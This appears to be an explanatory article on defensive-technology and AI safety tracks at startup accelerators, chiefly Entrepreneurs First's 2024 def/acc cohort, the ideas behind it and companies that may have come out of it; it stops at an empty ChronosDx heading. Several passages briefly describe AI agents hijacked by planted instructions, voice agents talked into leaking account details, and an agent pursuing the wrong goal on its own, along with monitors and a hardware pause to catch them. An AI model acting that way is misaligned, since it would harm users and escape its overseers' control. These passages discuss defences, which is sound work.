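# Defensive-technology and AI safety tracks at general startup accelerators

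## How accelerators work and what "defensive technology" means

A startup accelerator is a programme that takes founders in groups for a few months and gives them money, advice and introductions to investors, usually in return for a share of the company. General accelerators fund companies of every kind. Some have opened tracks for companies that defend against large risks or make artificial intelligence safer. A track is a themed part of the programme with its own call for applicants. The first well-known example was the "def/acc" cohort that the accelerator Entrepreneurs First ran in London in 2024. Matt Clifford, the accelerator's co-founder, describes the cohort as a programme for founders whose companies would help a future with powerful AI go well.

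A track of this kind puts a theory about which technologies the world needs inside an investment model that has needs of its own.

### From application to demo day

Y Combinator, in San Francisco, is the best-known general accelerator. Any startup in the world can apply, without an introduction. The typical applicant is a team with an idea, but the programme also accepts solo founders. According to Y Combinator's *Frequently Asked Questions*, about 40% of the companies in each batch are just an idea when they are accepted, and most have no revenue, while 7% of companies in recent batches were already making more than $50,000 a month. Rejected startups can reapply, and about half the companies in a typical batch had applied more than once.

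The programme lasts three months and runs four times a year. It opens with a three-day gathering, after which the partners, who are the investors running the programme, divide the companies into three groups and then into sections of six to ten. Most of the work happens in "office hours", where partners advise founders in groups every two weeks and individually as often as the founders like. Successful founders give off-the-record talks each week. On demo day, about eleven weeks in, the companies present to an invited audience of investors. For some weeks afterwards, the partners help founders interpret the investors' replies.

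According to Y Combinator's *What Happens at YC*, the program is meant to leave companies with a better product, more users, and more options for raising money. Both these goals and the help companies receive are commercial. Companies often find their first 40 to 50 paying customers within the Y Combinator community, which is much more useful to a company selling accounting software than to one making pandemic sensors.

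Entrepreneurs First begins earlier, assessing applicants as individuals who need neither a cofounder nor an idea. For the first 12 weeks, participants live on a grant while they try out partners and projects, and the organisation expects 80% of them to find a cofounder within eight weeks. An investment committee then assesses the new teams. Those it approves receive up to $250,000 and move to San Francisco for another 12 weeks, leading up to a demo day. Entrepreneurs First says that more than 200 partners at venture capital firms attend and that teams usually raise $1 million to $7 million within a couple of weeks of pitching.

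When an accelerator takes individuals, a theme can change what they decide to work on, whereas with existing teams it mostly selects among ideas people already have. A themed track for individuals is therefore more likely to produce a company that would not otherwise exist, but the people choosing the participants know very little about what those companies will be.

### What the investor buys

A three-week-old company is hard to price, so early investors often use a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", which Y Combinator introduced in 2013. The investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company first sells shares at an agreed price. According to Y Combinator's *Download the Safe*, the two sides usually negotiate only one term, the valuation cap. This is the highest company value at which the money turns into shares, so a lower cap gives the investor a larger stake. Since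 2018 the standard version has measured that stake after counting all the SAFE money, which lets founders see immediately how much of the company they have sold.

Y Combinator's deal combines two of these contracts. It pays $125,000 for a fixed 7%, and another $375,000 on a SAFE with no cap and a "most favoured nation" clause, which gives Y Combinator the best terms the company offers any later SAFE investor. Kirsty Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal* gives an example in which later investors accept a $15 million cap, so the $375,000 becomes 2.5% of the company and Y Combinator's total stake is 9.5%. The median startup that raised $500,000 in 2025 sold 7%, according to Walker (2025) in *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms*. Walker therefore finds the deal normal, but this compares the whole $500,000 with only the fixed part of Y Combinator's stake. On Nathoo's figures, Y Combinator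 takes about a third more than the median investor, and founders have to decide whether the programme is worth the extra equity.

Small stakes in tiny companies only make sense if a few of the companies become very large. In 2024, for example, Entrepreneurs First paid $125,000 for 8% of each company, which valued the whole company at about $1.56 million ($125,000 ÷ 0.08). For simplicity, this calculation leaves out the further $125,000 it invested on a SAFE.

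As the company grows, it sells new shares to new investors, which shrinks the early stake. A total dilution of 60% is a reasonable assumption, because four funding rounds that each sell 20% of the company leave an early investor with 41% of the original stake. At 60% dilution, the 8% stake becomes 3.2%.

| What becomes of the company | Value of the 3.2% stake | Multiple of the $125,000 |
|---|---|---|
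| It sells for $100 million | $3.2 million | about 26 |
| It grows to be worth $10 billion | $320 million | 2,560 |

A 26-fold return on one investment has to make up for the investments that fail. If the accelerator makes 100 such investments, it spends $12.5 million. If four of the companies then sell for $100 million each and the other 96 fail, it gets back $12.8 million, which covers the investments but leaves almost nothing for salaries, offices or grants. If one company reaches $10 billion and the other 99 fail, it gets back more than 25 times everything it invested.

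Investors call a company "venture-scale" if it could grow large enough for one investment to make up for many failed ones. Entrepreneurs First, for example, advertises that it builds "unicorn" teams, a unicorn being a private company worth at least $1 billion. A business that would reliably protect a few hundred hospitals and eventually sell for $40 million may do a lot of good, but it is a poor investment by this standard. This is why people worry about mission drift, a company's gradual move from its stated purpose towards what customers or investors will pay for.

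### Defensive acceleration

The theory behind the tracks comes from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain. In late 2023 he published an essay on techno-optimism during a dispute between "effective accelerationists" (e/acc), who wanted to speed up AI and other technology, and people who wanted to slow AI down because it might escape human control. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he described the drawing that opens the essay. A boy stands on a road with a bear behind him. In the accelerationist version, the road leads straight to a bright castle, so the boy should run. In Buterin's version, the bear is still there but the road forks and one branch ends at a dark castle, so it is dangerous both to stand still and to run without looking.

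Buterin argues that people can choose which path to take by choosing what to build. Some technologies make it easier to harm people and some make it easier to resist harm. He thinks profit alone will not favour the second kind, so society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He called this d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, but also decentralised, democratic and differential. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about catastrophic risk, proposed an earlier version of the idea in 2002. His "differential technological development" meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

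Buterin sorts defences into physical things and information, and divides each again.

- Physical defence on the large scale covers armour and missile interception, but he thinks resilient infrastructure deserves more attention, such as supplies and communications that keep working when long supply chains break.
- Biological defence covers vaccines, cleaner indoor air, cheap tests and early detection of epidemics.
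- Cyber defence is for cases where everyone can agree who the attacker is, as when a thief breaks into a digital wallet. His examples include hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a fact about oneself without revealing anything else.
- Information defence is for cases where people disagree about who is attacking whom, as with misinformation. He likes Community Notes, the system on the social network X that shows a correction when users from opposing political camps both rate it helpful.

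In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) insists that the other meanings of "d" matter too. He warns that defence without decentralisation gives power to a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. The accelerator version is looser: *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) defines def/acc as building technology that protects people from the biggest threats, without requiring decentralisation. A surveillance tool that helps a government catch terrorists could therefore meet Clifford's definition but not Buterin's.

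### Tools that serve both sides

Clifford recommended Buterin's essay to applicants along with one by Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute. That winter, Nielsen wrote two sets of notes on the idea, in which he explained the main objection to it, that often nobody can tell which technologies are defensive.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) tests the category of defensive technology on five cases. Clifford uses better missile defence as an example of what he wants, but many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack depends on weapons that can destroy a country, but its purpose is to stop anyone from using such weapons. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly defensive on balance, though an aggressor could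 immunise his own side before spreading a disease. Some people see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, while others, including Bostrom, see it as a reckless danger. Brain-computer interfaces might help humans keep up with AI, or might give a company or a state access to people's minds. Nielsen had heard well-informed people call them "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive.

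Buterin anticipated the objection in his 2023 essay, conceding that any sorting of technologies into offensive and defensive would be imperfect. Nuclear weapons favour attack, he wrote, while nuclear power favours neither side. He compared "defence" to "freedom", a word people find useful without agreeing on every case, and argued that unclear edges are a reason to study the principle more closely, not to drop it. His 2025 version adds a working test, which is to build things that are inherently more useful for protecting than for destroying, so that safety does not depend on the right people being in charge.

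This answer works well for air filters, but less well for the products an accelerator is likely to see. Nielsen grants that existing technologies are often easy to judge, and gives fire-resistant building materials as a clear case of defence. But startups make new technologies, whose long-run effects are hard to forecast. He advises having independent people from different backgrounds regularly judge each line of work, which an admissions interview does not do.

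Buterin's discussion of brain-computer interfaces shows how much it can matter who builds a technology. He favours the interfaces but knows their dangers. He hopes that a security-minded open-source movement will lead the field, rather than proprietary companies and venture capital funds (quoted in Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*).

Defensive technology may also arrive too late. The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said that such defences would matter if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might be three. He granted in 2025 that building defences is not enough on short timelines. He proposed making people legally liable for harm caused by their AI systems and, if that proved too weak, creating a means of pausing AI hardware worldwide. The world would then use the time gained to develop defensive technology.

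The most awkward point for an accelerator is that safety is often a public good. Public goods benefit everyone whether or not they pay, and markets supply too little of them. Nielsen's example is the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created; he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. He asks how the market would have to change to reward safety, and finds no answer in Buterin's essay. In 2023 Buterin told developers to "build profitable things", but more selectively. By 2025 he wrote that open-source defence can sometimes support a successful business, but that important projects often need continuing public-goods funding. An accelerator that takes equity can back only the part of his list that somebody will pay a great deal for.

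### Military defence, defensive technology, AI security and AI safety

The threats Clifford includes range from pandemics and cybercrime to powerful AI and nuclear war. This category is so broad that four kinds of company are easily confused. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what each protects, and from whom.

In the military industry, "defence" means technology for armed forces, whatever its effect, so it includes both a system that shoots down incoming rockets and a drone that bombs a trench. Buterin defines defensive technology by its effect. It protects people against a large risk and gives little help to an attacker. Monitoring a city's wastewater for new viruses fits this definition, and the buyer would more likely be a health agency than an army. The rocket interceptor may fit both definitions, subject to Nielsen's doubts about shields, but the drone fits only the military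 one.

AI security protects AI systems, and the organisations that use them, from attack, theft and misuse. A typical product is a filter that checks the emails and web pages an AI agent reads for hidden instructions that an attacker has planted. AI safety aims to reduce serious harm from the AI systems themselves, including the loss of human control over them. Such harm can occur without an attacker. For example, an agent might pursue the wrong goal on its own, which the filter would not prevent. Some products serve both purposes, such as software that records an agent's actions and halts suspicious ones, which could catch both a hijacked agent and one that has gone wrong by itself.

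The chip in Buterin's proposal for pausing AI hardware would be a pure AI safety product. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a secure chip that lets a machine run only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Every machine would use the same signatures, so nobody could exempt a particular data centre. In an emergency, withholding them could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. A bank has an ordinary business reason to buy the filter, since a hijacked agent could soon cost it money, but a data centre owner has no such reason to buy a chip that lets other people switch off its machines. A startup that makes the chip will therefore have few customers until a law requires it.

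## Entrepreneurs First's def/acc cohort, 2024

### From Bletchley Park to a startup cohort

Matt Clifford came to defensive acceleration through his government work on AI. He and Alice Bentinck left the consultancy McKinsey in 2011 to start Entrepreneurs First in London, and he was its chief executive for twelve years. In 2023 he led the design of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. That August he took a sabbatical to serve as the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. He and Jonathan Black led the preparations and the negotiations with attending countries and companies.

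After the summit, Bentinck replaced Clifford as chief executive, and he stayed on as chair. In his career profile, Clifford says he wanted more time for founders and for AI. Sifted's *Entrepreneurs First CEO Alice Bentinck* (2025) reports that he stepped down to focus on his work with the government.

On 20 May 2024 Clifford announced that he would personally run a small def/acc cohort in London that September. He wrote that since returning from the summit he had asked himself what he could do in the private sector to help AI turn out well, and had decided to help people build defensive AI companies.

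He had been reading Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* and wondering how to prevent such a war. He thought people could either "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating the dangerous technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. With better missile defence, he wrote, Jacobsen's book would end happily after a few pages. He did not think technology would be enough by itself, but he called better defences "close to a free lunch", worth having whatever one believes about regulation or popular movements.

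Missile defence is a poor example of a free lunch because, as Nielsen points out, a country behind a good shield may be more willing to strike first. The two options, banning a technology or building a defence against it, also leave out much of AI safety. Researchers who make an AI system reliably do what its operators intend are changing the system itself. A startup could sell this work, but Clifford's spear metaphor points founders towards threats from somebody else.

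### Five questions for founders

Clifford was interested in AI risks that technology might reduce, "and produce some great companies in the process". He offered applicants five questions, which in substance were these:

1. What would it take, technically, for a world full of capable AI agents, perhaps billions of them, to go well?
2. What will governments need in order to fight terrorists and others who may have much stronger means of cyberattack?
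3. How can people keep a shared sense of what is real when much of the information around them is hostile?
4. How can technology protect or extend people's control over their own lives once AI is powerful?
5. How can technology prevent, detect or limit another pandemic, whether natural or engineered?

Only the first and fourth are about AI itself. The second and third concern harm that people do to each other, which AI makes easier, and the fifth includes naturally occurring diseases. Those three match Buterin's cyber, information and biological defence quite closely. Clifford suggests "Community notes for everything" as an answer to the third.

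The first question is broad enough to cover both a company that monitors AI agents for signs of going wrong and one that handles payments between agents. None of Clifford's five questions is specifically about how people could keep control of a system more capable than its makers, the problem that worries many AI safety researchers most, though someone with an answer could have applied under the first.

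Clifford's later descriptions of the programme are even looser. His career profile describes def/acc as advancing technologies that lead to desirable futures and "defend our values". On his website, he asks only that the companies help a future with powerful AI go well, which a company could do without working on defence.

### Terms, advisers and cloud credits

The investment terms were the same as in every other Entrepreneurs First programme. Entrepreneurs First paid teams a stipend for the first 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest at the end of that period. If it invested, it paid $125,000 for 8% of the company and put in another $125,000 on a SAFE with a most-favoured-nation clause. The team then spent 12 more weeks preparing for a seed round, with the option of doing so in San Francisco.

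The option let Entrepreneurs First watch each project for 12 weeks before committing more than living expenses. The accelerator could then turn down a team whose protective product had too small a market. Clifford announced no term that would hold a funded company to its defensive purpose, so a company could take the money and later pivot to something with no protective value.

The investment was also expensive for founders. If later investors accept a $15 million valuation cap, as in Nathoo's example for Y Combinator, the second $125,000 becomes about 0.8% of the company, and Entrepreneurs First owns 8.8% for $250,000. Y Combinator owns 9.5% for $500,000 in the same example, so Entrepreneurs First took nearly twice as much of the company per dollar. Founders who arrived alone also got a stipend and a pool of possible cofounders.

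Entrepreneurs First usually took only individuals, but Clifford would accept "a very small number" of teams that were already building. They would get the same terms, except that the investment would come at the start instead of after 12 weeks. Such a team could have applied to Y Combinator and kept more of its shares, so those that came to Clifford presumably cared about the theme or about access to him and his contacts, unless they had no better offer.

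He did offer a lot of access. He would run the programme himself and advise every team it funded. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a backer of Entrepreneurs First, would launch it with him at an event in London on 30 May. Clifford also named five people who had agreed to get involved:

- Jack Clark, one of the founders of the AI company Anthropic
- Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google
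- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who had worked on national security in government
- Kate Bingham, who had led Britain's Vaccine Taskforce
- Patrick Vallance, previously the British government's chief scientific adviser

Few founders without a company could get a meeting with any of these people. Bingham and Vallance could tell a biosecurity startup how governments buy vaccines and tests, and Matheny knew about national security. Clark was the only one of the five from a company that builds frontier AI models. Clifford did not say how much time each would give, and "get involved" could mean anything from one talk to regular advice.

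The timetable was short, with 15 weeks between the announcement and the start. Applications had an early deadline of 12 June and a final deadline of 17 July, and Clifford filled places on a rolling basis. The last date for joining was 2 September.

Microsoft offered the cohort's startups up to $350,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud computing service, and became the exclusive cloud partner. The wording doesn't make clear whether the limit applied to each company or to the whole cohort. If it was for each company, the credits were nominally worth more than the cash investment. They would have covered renting the specialised chips needed to train AI models and using models from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. This was much more valuable to a team building an AI monitor or a deepfake detector than to one making air filters. The offer was also ordinary marketing, since a startup that builds its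 product on Azure may well stay there when the credits run out.

Clifford also worked for the government while running the cohort. In July 2024, between the announcement and the start, the new British government asked him to write its AI Opportunities Action Plan. In January 2025 he became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) publicly lists four roles he held by that April: director of Entrepreneurs First, vice chair of the AI Safety Institute's external advisory board, adviser to the Prime Minister, and chair of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. These roles made him an unusually well-connected adviser for founders hoping to sell to the government. They also created a potential conflict of interest, because he was advising the state on AI while his firm invested in AI companies.

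### No sign of a second cohort

The programme produced several companies, but Entrepreneurs First seems never to have run another def/acc cohort. Someone at the firm had more in mind, since Microsoft's post invited readers to register their interest in "future cohorts" with James Richards of Entrepreneurs First. The later London programmes were general. EnSpire Oxford advertised the cohort starting in April 2025 in a notice titled *Entrepreneur First*, promising ambitious peers who were each committed to finding a cofounder and building a startup, and used much the same words for the July cohort. Neither notice had a defensive theme.

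Clifford's website mentions only one programme, in 2024. None of this is a statement that Entrepreneurs First dropped the idea, and it may have discussed a second cohort privately. But it would be odd to run one without advertising it, because a themed cohort needs applicants who care about the theme.

### Two interns and a hackathon

The theme resurfaced at the firm in September 2025, when two interns, Prince and Muthu, organised a hackathon. They describe it in a blog post, *Hacking away at p(doom)*. The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Prince's mentor, James Richards, had told him to do something ambitious in his last two weeks at the firm. Microsoft had named Richards as the contact for future def/acc cohorts.

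The interns went ahead without asking the wider team for permission, and in their post they apologise to their manager. Entrepreneurs First tolerated the event but would not spend much on it. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, agreed to co-host and provided most of the money. Workshop Labs, an AI safety startup, and Geodesic Research also sponsored the event. The interns recommend keeping about 5% of an event's costs in reserve and put that at roughly £200 for theirs, which implies a total of around £4,000. By comparison, Entrepreneurs First was offering up to $250,000 to each company it backed.

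The organisers first thought of the event as an AI safety hackathon, then renamed it an AI "security" hackathon to broaden its appeal. Entrepreneurs First's event listing, *AI Security Hackathon*, still required projects to contribute to either AI security or safety, and to be "venture scalable". The suggested projects leaned towards security. They included detecting fraud that uses AI-generated voices, infrastructure for running frontier models securely, and sandboxes (sealed environments that limit what an AI agent can touch). The listing also suggested tools for red-teaming (deliberately provoking a system into bad behaviour to find its faults) and a service for evaluating models.

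The new, commercial-sounding name was a small concession, and the organisers still recruited mainly among people worried about AI safety. They posted in the field's chat groups and wrote to strangers at AI companies and safety organisations. *AI Security Hackathon*, prince's post on an effective altruism forum, appealed openly to concern about existential risk by inviting engineers "who want to reduce P(doom)".

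More than 160 people registered for about 30 places. The interns interviewed the most promising applicants and chose among them using the traits Entrepreneurs First looks for in founders. For a few days they worried that they had been too selective, and they filled the remaining places by messaging more people on LinkedIn. On Saturday 6 September, Clifford gave the opening talk, and a dozen teams then worked for over 12 hours. The organisers visited each team during the day because they feared people would focus on one criterion and forget the other.

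Three teams won prizes:

| Project | What it does | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Crux | Rewrites programs from C and C++ in Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws | £750 for each of two people |
| Socrates | Invents scenarios and conversations that might reveal dangerous behaviour in an AI system | £250 for each of two people |
| SecureMCP | Protects AI tools against planted instructions and leaks of personal information | £50 for each of four people |

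Socrates is the closest of the three to AI safety, since it looks for faults in the AI system itself. SecureMCP is AI security. Crux, which took £1,500 of the £2,200, is ordinary cyber defence and would be useful even if language models didn't exist. It probably also has the most obvious customers, since much old software is written in C and C++. One day and twelve teams are not enough to establish a pattern, but one would expect this result when judges score protection and market size together.

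Prince and Muthu, who ran the event, were delighted with the results. They reported that two participants applied to Entrepreneurs First straight afterwards, hoping to start AI security companies. One of the winners was about to begin a work trial at Workshop Labs, at least one person kept working on SecureMCP, and the two sponsors informally agreed to collaborate on research. Entrepreneurs First also learned of some people it might recruit later. This is a good return on £4,000, although the account comes from the organisers soon after the event, and nobody had yet founded a company.

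The two interns, whose internships were ending, also urged safety researchers in the post to start companies, arguing that the scale of an effort matters as well as its direction. Their post was the clearest public argument for safety startups to come out of Entrepreneurs First after 2024, though the firm had made a similar case in the event listing.

### BlueDot picks up the name

Prince and Muthu planned a second hackathon with BlueDot and both sponsors for 22 November. A larger one, called BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon*, took place in London on 21–23 November. It was probably the successor to the planned event, but the announcement did not mention Entrepreneurs First. BlueDot and Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, hosted it, and Halcyon Futures sponsored it. The organisers expected more than 70 people in London and over a thousand worldwide. Participants in other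 cities could compete for $10,000 in prizes and a paid trip to London, according to one local notice for the *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon*.

The Montréal notice for the *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* defines def/acc almost exactly as Clifford did in May 2024 and uses the phrase "strengthening the shield".

BlueDot, however, suggested different projects: methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, ways to measure and correct the values that AI systems pursue, and trusted models that monitor untrusted ones. All of these address AI systems that go wrong by themselves, which Clifford's five questions mostly left out. BlueDot also asked for pathogen monitoring, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and the rewriting of C++ programs in Rust, which had been Crux's idea in September. Without requiring projects to be venture-scalable, BlueDot arrived at a list closer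 to AI safety research. It still promised good participants a route to turning their work into an organisation.

### The move to San Francisco

Entrepreneurs First was also shifting its programmes towards the United States. It had sent its first batch of companies to San Francisco in early 2024 as an experiment, a few months before Clifford announced the def/acc cohort. Sifted's *Entrepreneurs First scraps France and Germany schemes in favour of US* (2 October 2025) reported that the firm was closing its French cohort and moving its two-month German residency for recent graduates to the San Francisco Bay Area. Staff in Paris would look for founders across Europe to send to the British and American programmes.

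Bentinck gave commercial reasons. Founders kept asking for more time in the US, and American customers were quick to try new products. Some companies reached hundreds of thousands of dollars in annual recurring revenue within three months of arriving. The plan for 2026 had three residencies in San Francisco, three cohorts in London and Bangalore, and a year-round San Francisco cohort, but no themed cohort.

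Entrepreneurs First kept its London cohort, which Bentinck had told Sifted that July produced 40% of the firm's startups each year. The second half of the programme changed. In 2024 the def/acc teams could choose whether to go to San Francisco, but by March 2026 the firm was incorporating all its companies in the US and expected them to build from San Francisco once it had invested. On its home page, the firm now asks applicants for "the ambition to build a company in the U.S."

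This suits an AI security company that sells to large technology firms. It is harder on a team that wants to sell pandemic monitoring to British health agencies or counter-terrorism tools to the British government, two of the needs Clifford had listed. Public agencies also tend to buy slowly, whereas Bentinck argues for San Francisco because customers there buy quickly.

Investors liked the new strategy, and in March 2026 Entrepreneurs First raised $200 million at a $1.3 billion valuation. The backers included Hoffman and Schmidt, whom Clifford had recruited for def/acc. Bentinck said in *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise* (Lewin, 2026) that most of the companies in the firm's programmes were now in applied AI and "deeptech", meaning technology based on hard science or engineering. The firm did not mention defensive technology when it announced the funding.

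Jack Clark still opened with existential risk from AI when he gave the keynote at an October 2025 demo day for 20 companies from the general cohort, according to TBPN Digest's *Entrepreneur First's Alice Bentinck on finding pre-idea founders* (2025).

### How much depended on Clifford

Clifford left his post as the Prime Minister's adviser in the summer of 2025 for personal reasons (Nugent, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*, 2025). In April 2026 he also stepped back at Entrepreneurs First, becoming non-executive chair and planning to work one day a week, focusing on the firm's most promising AI companies and on British technological independence (de la Maza, *Matt Clifford Steps Down from EF Executive Role*). Later that year he joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, The Stack reported. He at first meant to remain chair of ARIA,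 but resigned on 7 September after a member of parliament called holding both roles a conflict of interest (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). He is still non-executive chair of Entrepreneurs First.

Neither Clifford nor Bentinck has said publicly why the track ended. Clifford, its sponsor, stepped back in April 2026, which is too late to explain the ending, because a second cohort on the same calendar would already have finished. His government work fits the timing better, since he was still at Number 10 in May 2025, when he would have had to announce an autumn programme. But he had run the first cohort while writing a national AI plan. The American strategy does not explain the ending neatly either, because it began before the first def/acc cohort. The results may have disappointed the firm, or it may have decided that founders with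 defensive ideas could join the general programme, as the two hackathon participants tried to do.

Most of what distinguished the def/acc track from Entrepreneurs First's ordinary programme came from Clifford. The stipend, equity and 24-week length were standard. The additions were his advice, his guests, the questions he put to founders and his willingness to admit a few existing teams. The only announced benefit from another organisation was Microsoft's credits. Clifford announced no separate fund and no commitment to repeat the programme. Without him, a second def/acc cohort would have differed from the ordinary programme only in its advertised theme, unless another senior person had taken it on.

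Advertising a theme might still have had some value, because it can sway people who arrive without an idea. Founders who already want to make AI safer can apply to the general programme, but the firm no longer publicly asks other founders to consider doing so.

In March 2026, Bentinck told Lewin that Entrepreneurs First had not sold any of its positions, so it still held any shares it had acquired in the companies from Clifford's cohort.

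## The companies that came out of Entrepreneurs First

Entrepreneurs First does not seem to have published a list of the companies from the def/acc cohort. Prince and Muthu, the interns who ran the 2025 hackathon, wrote that the cohort created companies building defensive technologies, but named none. To reassure safety researchers that a startup could do useful work, they listed five companies, Goodfire, Conjecture, Lakera, Andon Labs and Workshop Labs, without connecting any of them to the cohort. A successful AI safety company from their employer's programme would have been the obvious example, so there probably wasn't a well-known one by September 2025.

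On his website, Clifford lists nine companies that Entrepreneurs First has funded, including the healthcare software firm Accurx and the voice AI firm PolyAI. He doesn't mark any as def/acc, so dates are the best guide to whether any are.

### The April 2025 demo day

Founders could join the def/acc cohort until 2 September 2024, and 24 weeks later is mid-February 2025. Entrepreneurs First held demo days in January and April 2025, so the cohort most likely presented in April. The April event's website lists companies alphabetically. Entrepreneurs First labelled none of the 24 from A51 to Ressl AI as def/acc, and most have nothing to do with defence. One automates holiday rental management, and another makes video advertisements.

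Four of the 24 do fit the theme:

- HelmGuard AI, in corporate cybersecurity
- Parakeet Security, which protects AI systems that talk
- Mutable Tactics, which makes software for teams of military robots
- ChronosDx, which makes biological sensors

By contrast, none of the 11 companies that Entrepreneurs First presented at the January event worked on cyber defence, biosecurity or AI safety. The closest was Interface, which checks safety procedures for industrial firms such as oil and gas companies. The increase from none to four would fit with the def/acc founders presenting in April, but the numbers are so small that it could be chance. Investors also see plenty of security startups without asking for them.

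The companies' histories are suggestive too. Mutable Tactics dates from August 2024, which fits Clifford's promise to start helping founders before September if they were ready. ChronosDx is older than the cohort and already had backing from HAX, the investment firm SOSV's programme for hardware startups. Clifford was willing to admit a few existing teams, which would explain how ChronosDx got in. But established companies also appeared at the January event, including one that had already raised $7.4 million, so a company's age is weak evidence on its own.

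The founders, their investors and Entrepreneurs First have not publicly settled whether any of the four companies belonged to the cohort. The companies are best treated as possible members, and an account of them describes the demo day, not necessarily the cohort.

### HelmGuard: from cybersecurity to compliance

HelmGuard's founders are John Daley, who spent eight years as an executive at the data company Palantir, and Jack Miller, a machine learning specialist who has researched AI security. Entrepreneurs First credits Daley with Palantir's largest cybersecurity deal, worth $200 million over five years. At the demo day, they presented HelmGuard as "the first cybersecurity superintelligence platform". The company had pilots at financial firms and four deals worth over $100,000 in late negotiation.

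Seventeen months later, the company was selling a more ordinary product and had raised $7.3 million to automate governance, risk and compliance, the work of proving to auditors and regulators that a company has its risks under control (Tech.eu, *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to move compliance beyond paperwork*, 2026). A bank, for example, may have hundreds of suppliers, any of which could let an attacker in. Its staff traditionally send each supplier a questionnaire, but the answers soon go out of date. HelmGuard's AI agents instead collect evidence directly from documents and computer systems, look for missing safeguards, and give citations and a record of their reasoning for people to review. The customers are in finance, insurance, healthcare and industry.

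HelmGuard seems to be doing well. Jack & Jill's recruitment advert *Founding Engineer, Agent Systems at Helmguard* mentions seven-figure revenue, though the advert is meant to attract applicants. Infinity Ventures and Frontline led the company's $7.3 million funding round, and Entrepreneurs First took part. SecurityWeek's *HelmGuard Raises $7.3 Million for Agentic GRC and Security* reports that the company will use the money to expand in the United States and hire engineers and sales staff.

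The most interesting product for AI safety, which HelmGuard is still developing, is software that would evaluate a customer's AI agents while they work. Miller argues, soundly, that an agent's risks change whenever its maker updates the model or gives it a new tool, so a certificate issued in January may be out of date by June. He also wants companies' agents to check one another's security claims continuously and exchange the results. This would be faster than exchanging documents, but one mistaken or compromised agent could pass a false assurance to many companies at once.

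Such software could also catch an agent that goes wrong by itself, so it comes closer to AI safety than anything else the four companies have announced. For now, HelmGuard's customers pay mainly to avoid paperwork. Daley says manual collection and assessment "burns thousands of hours annually".

### Parakeet: security for AI that talks

Parakeet Security sells AI laboratories and large companies protection against attacks on AI voice agents, which companies increasingly use to answer the telephone. A caller might persuade such an agent to reveal somebody's account details, or use sounds that the system misinterprets as instructions. The founders worked on Amazon's Alexa and Nova systems and at Cornell, Columbia and Oxford, according to CyberSecTools' *Parakeet Security*, an undated directory entry that may rest on the company's own description.

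At the demo day, Parakeet reported six pilots, nine design partnerships and possible deals worth $250,000. In a design partnership, a future customer helps shape an unfinished product, often without paying much for it. Entrepreneurs First called these numbers "unheard of" for such a young cybersecurity company. It is unclear how much of the $250,000 became revenue. The directory lists Silicon Valley entrepreneurs among the investors but doesn't give the amount invested.

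Parakeet does AI security in the strict sense. It protects the machine that answers the call, which also protects the company's customers, but it doesn't claim to protect a person who answers the phone and hears a cloned voice.

### Mutable Tactics: one officer, many drones

Colin MacLeod served as a British Army officer in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Enrique Muñoz de Cote is a researcher in robotics and reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by trial and reward. Before the demo day, their company, Mutable Tactics, won a Danish-Ukrainian contest for stopping hostile drones, beating 75 teams, including some from "primes", the large contractors that sell directly to defence ministries.

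The product has uses beyond contests. It is software through which an operator controls a group of drones in the air, at sea or on land. Martin (2026) explains how it works in *Mutable Tactics closes pre-seed funding round*, written on behalf of Seraphim Space, the lead investor. A commander states a goal and some limits, and the software turns these into actions that each drone can carry out. The drones adjust to one another as conditions change. A soldier with several drones can therefore steer the one doing the most urgent job while the software moves the others into position, then take over another when the first job is finished.

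Mutable Tactics raised $2.1 million in March 2026. The UK's National Security Strategic Investment Fund and Entrepreneurs First both contributed, according to Tech.eu's *British defence tech outfit Mutable Tactics raises over $2M in pre-seed round* (2026). The company planned to develop and test its software with two European governments.

Stopping hostile drones is defensive, but the software could coordinate an attack just as well, and Martin mentions no restriction to interception. She writes that the system keeps meaningful human control "at all times" and that officers can intervene whenever required. This is hard to square with the main selling point, that the drones keep working after they lose contact, because an officer can't intervene without a radio link. Until contact returns, human control consists of the limits the officer set beforehand, and how much protection they give depends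 on how well the software applies them to situations nobody foresaw.

*UK Startup Develops AI for Autonomous Military Drone Teams* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international monitor of AI incidents and hazards, raises a similar concern. According to its AI-generated summary, relying less on one operator per drone increases the future risks of autonomous military operations. The summary reports no actual harm, and the OECD does not present the entry as its official view.

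### ChronosDx: a sensor that could detect many things

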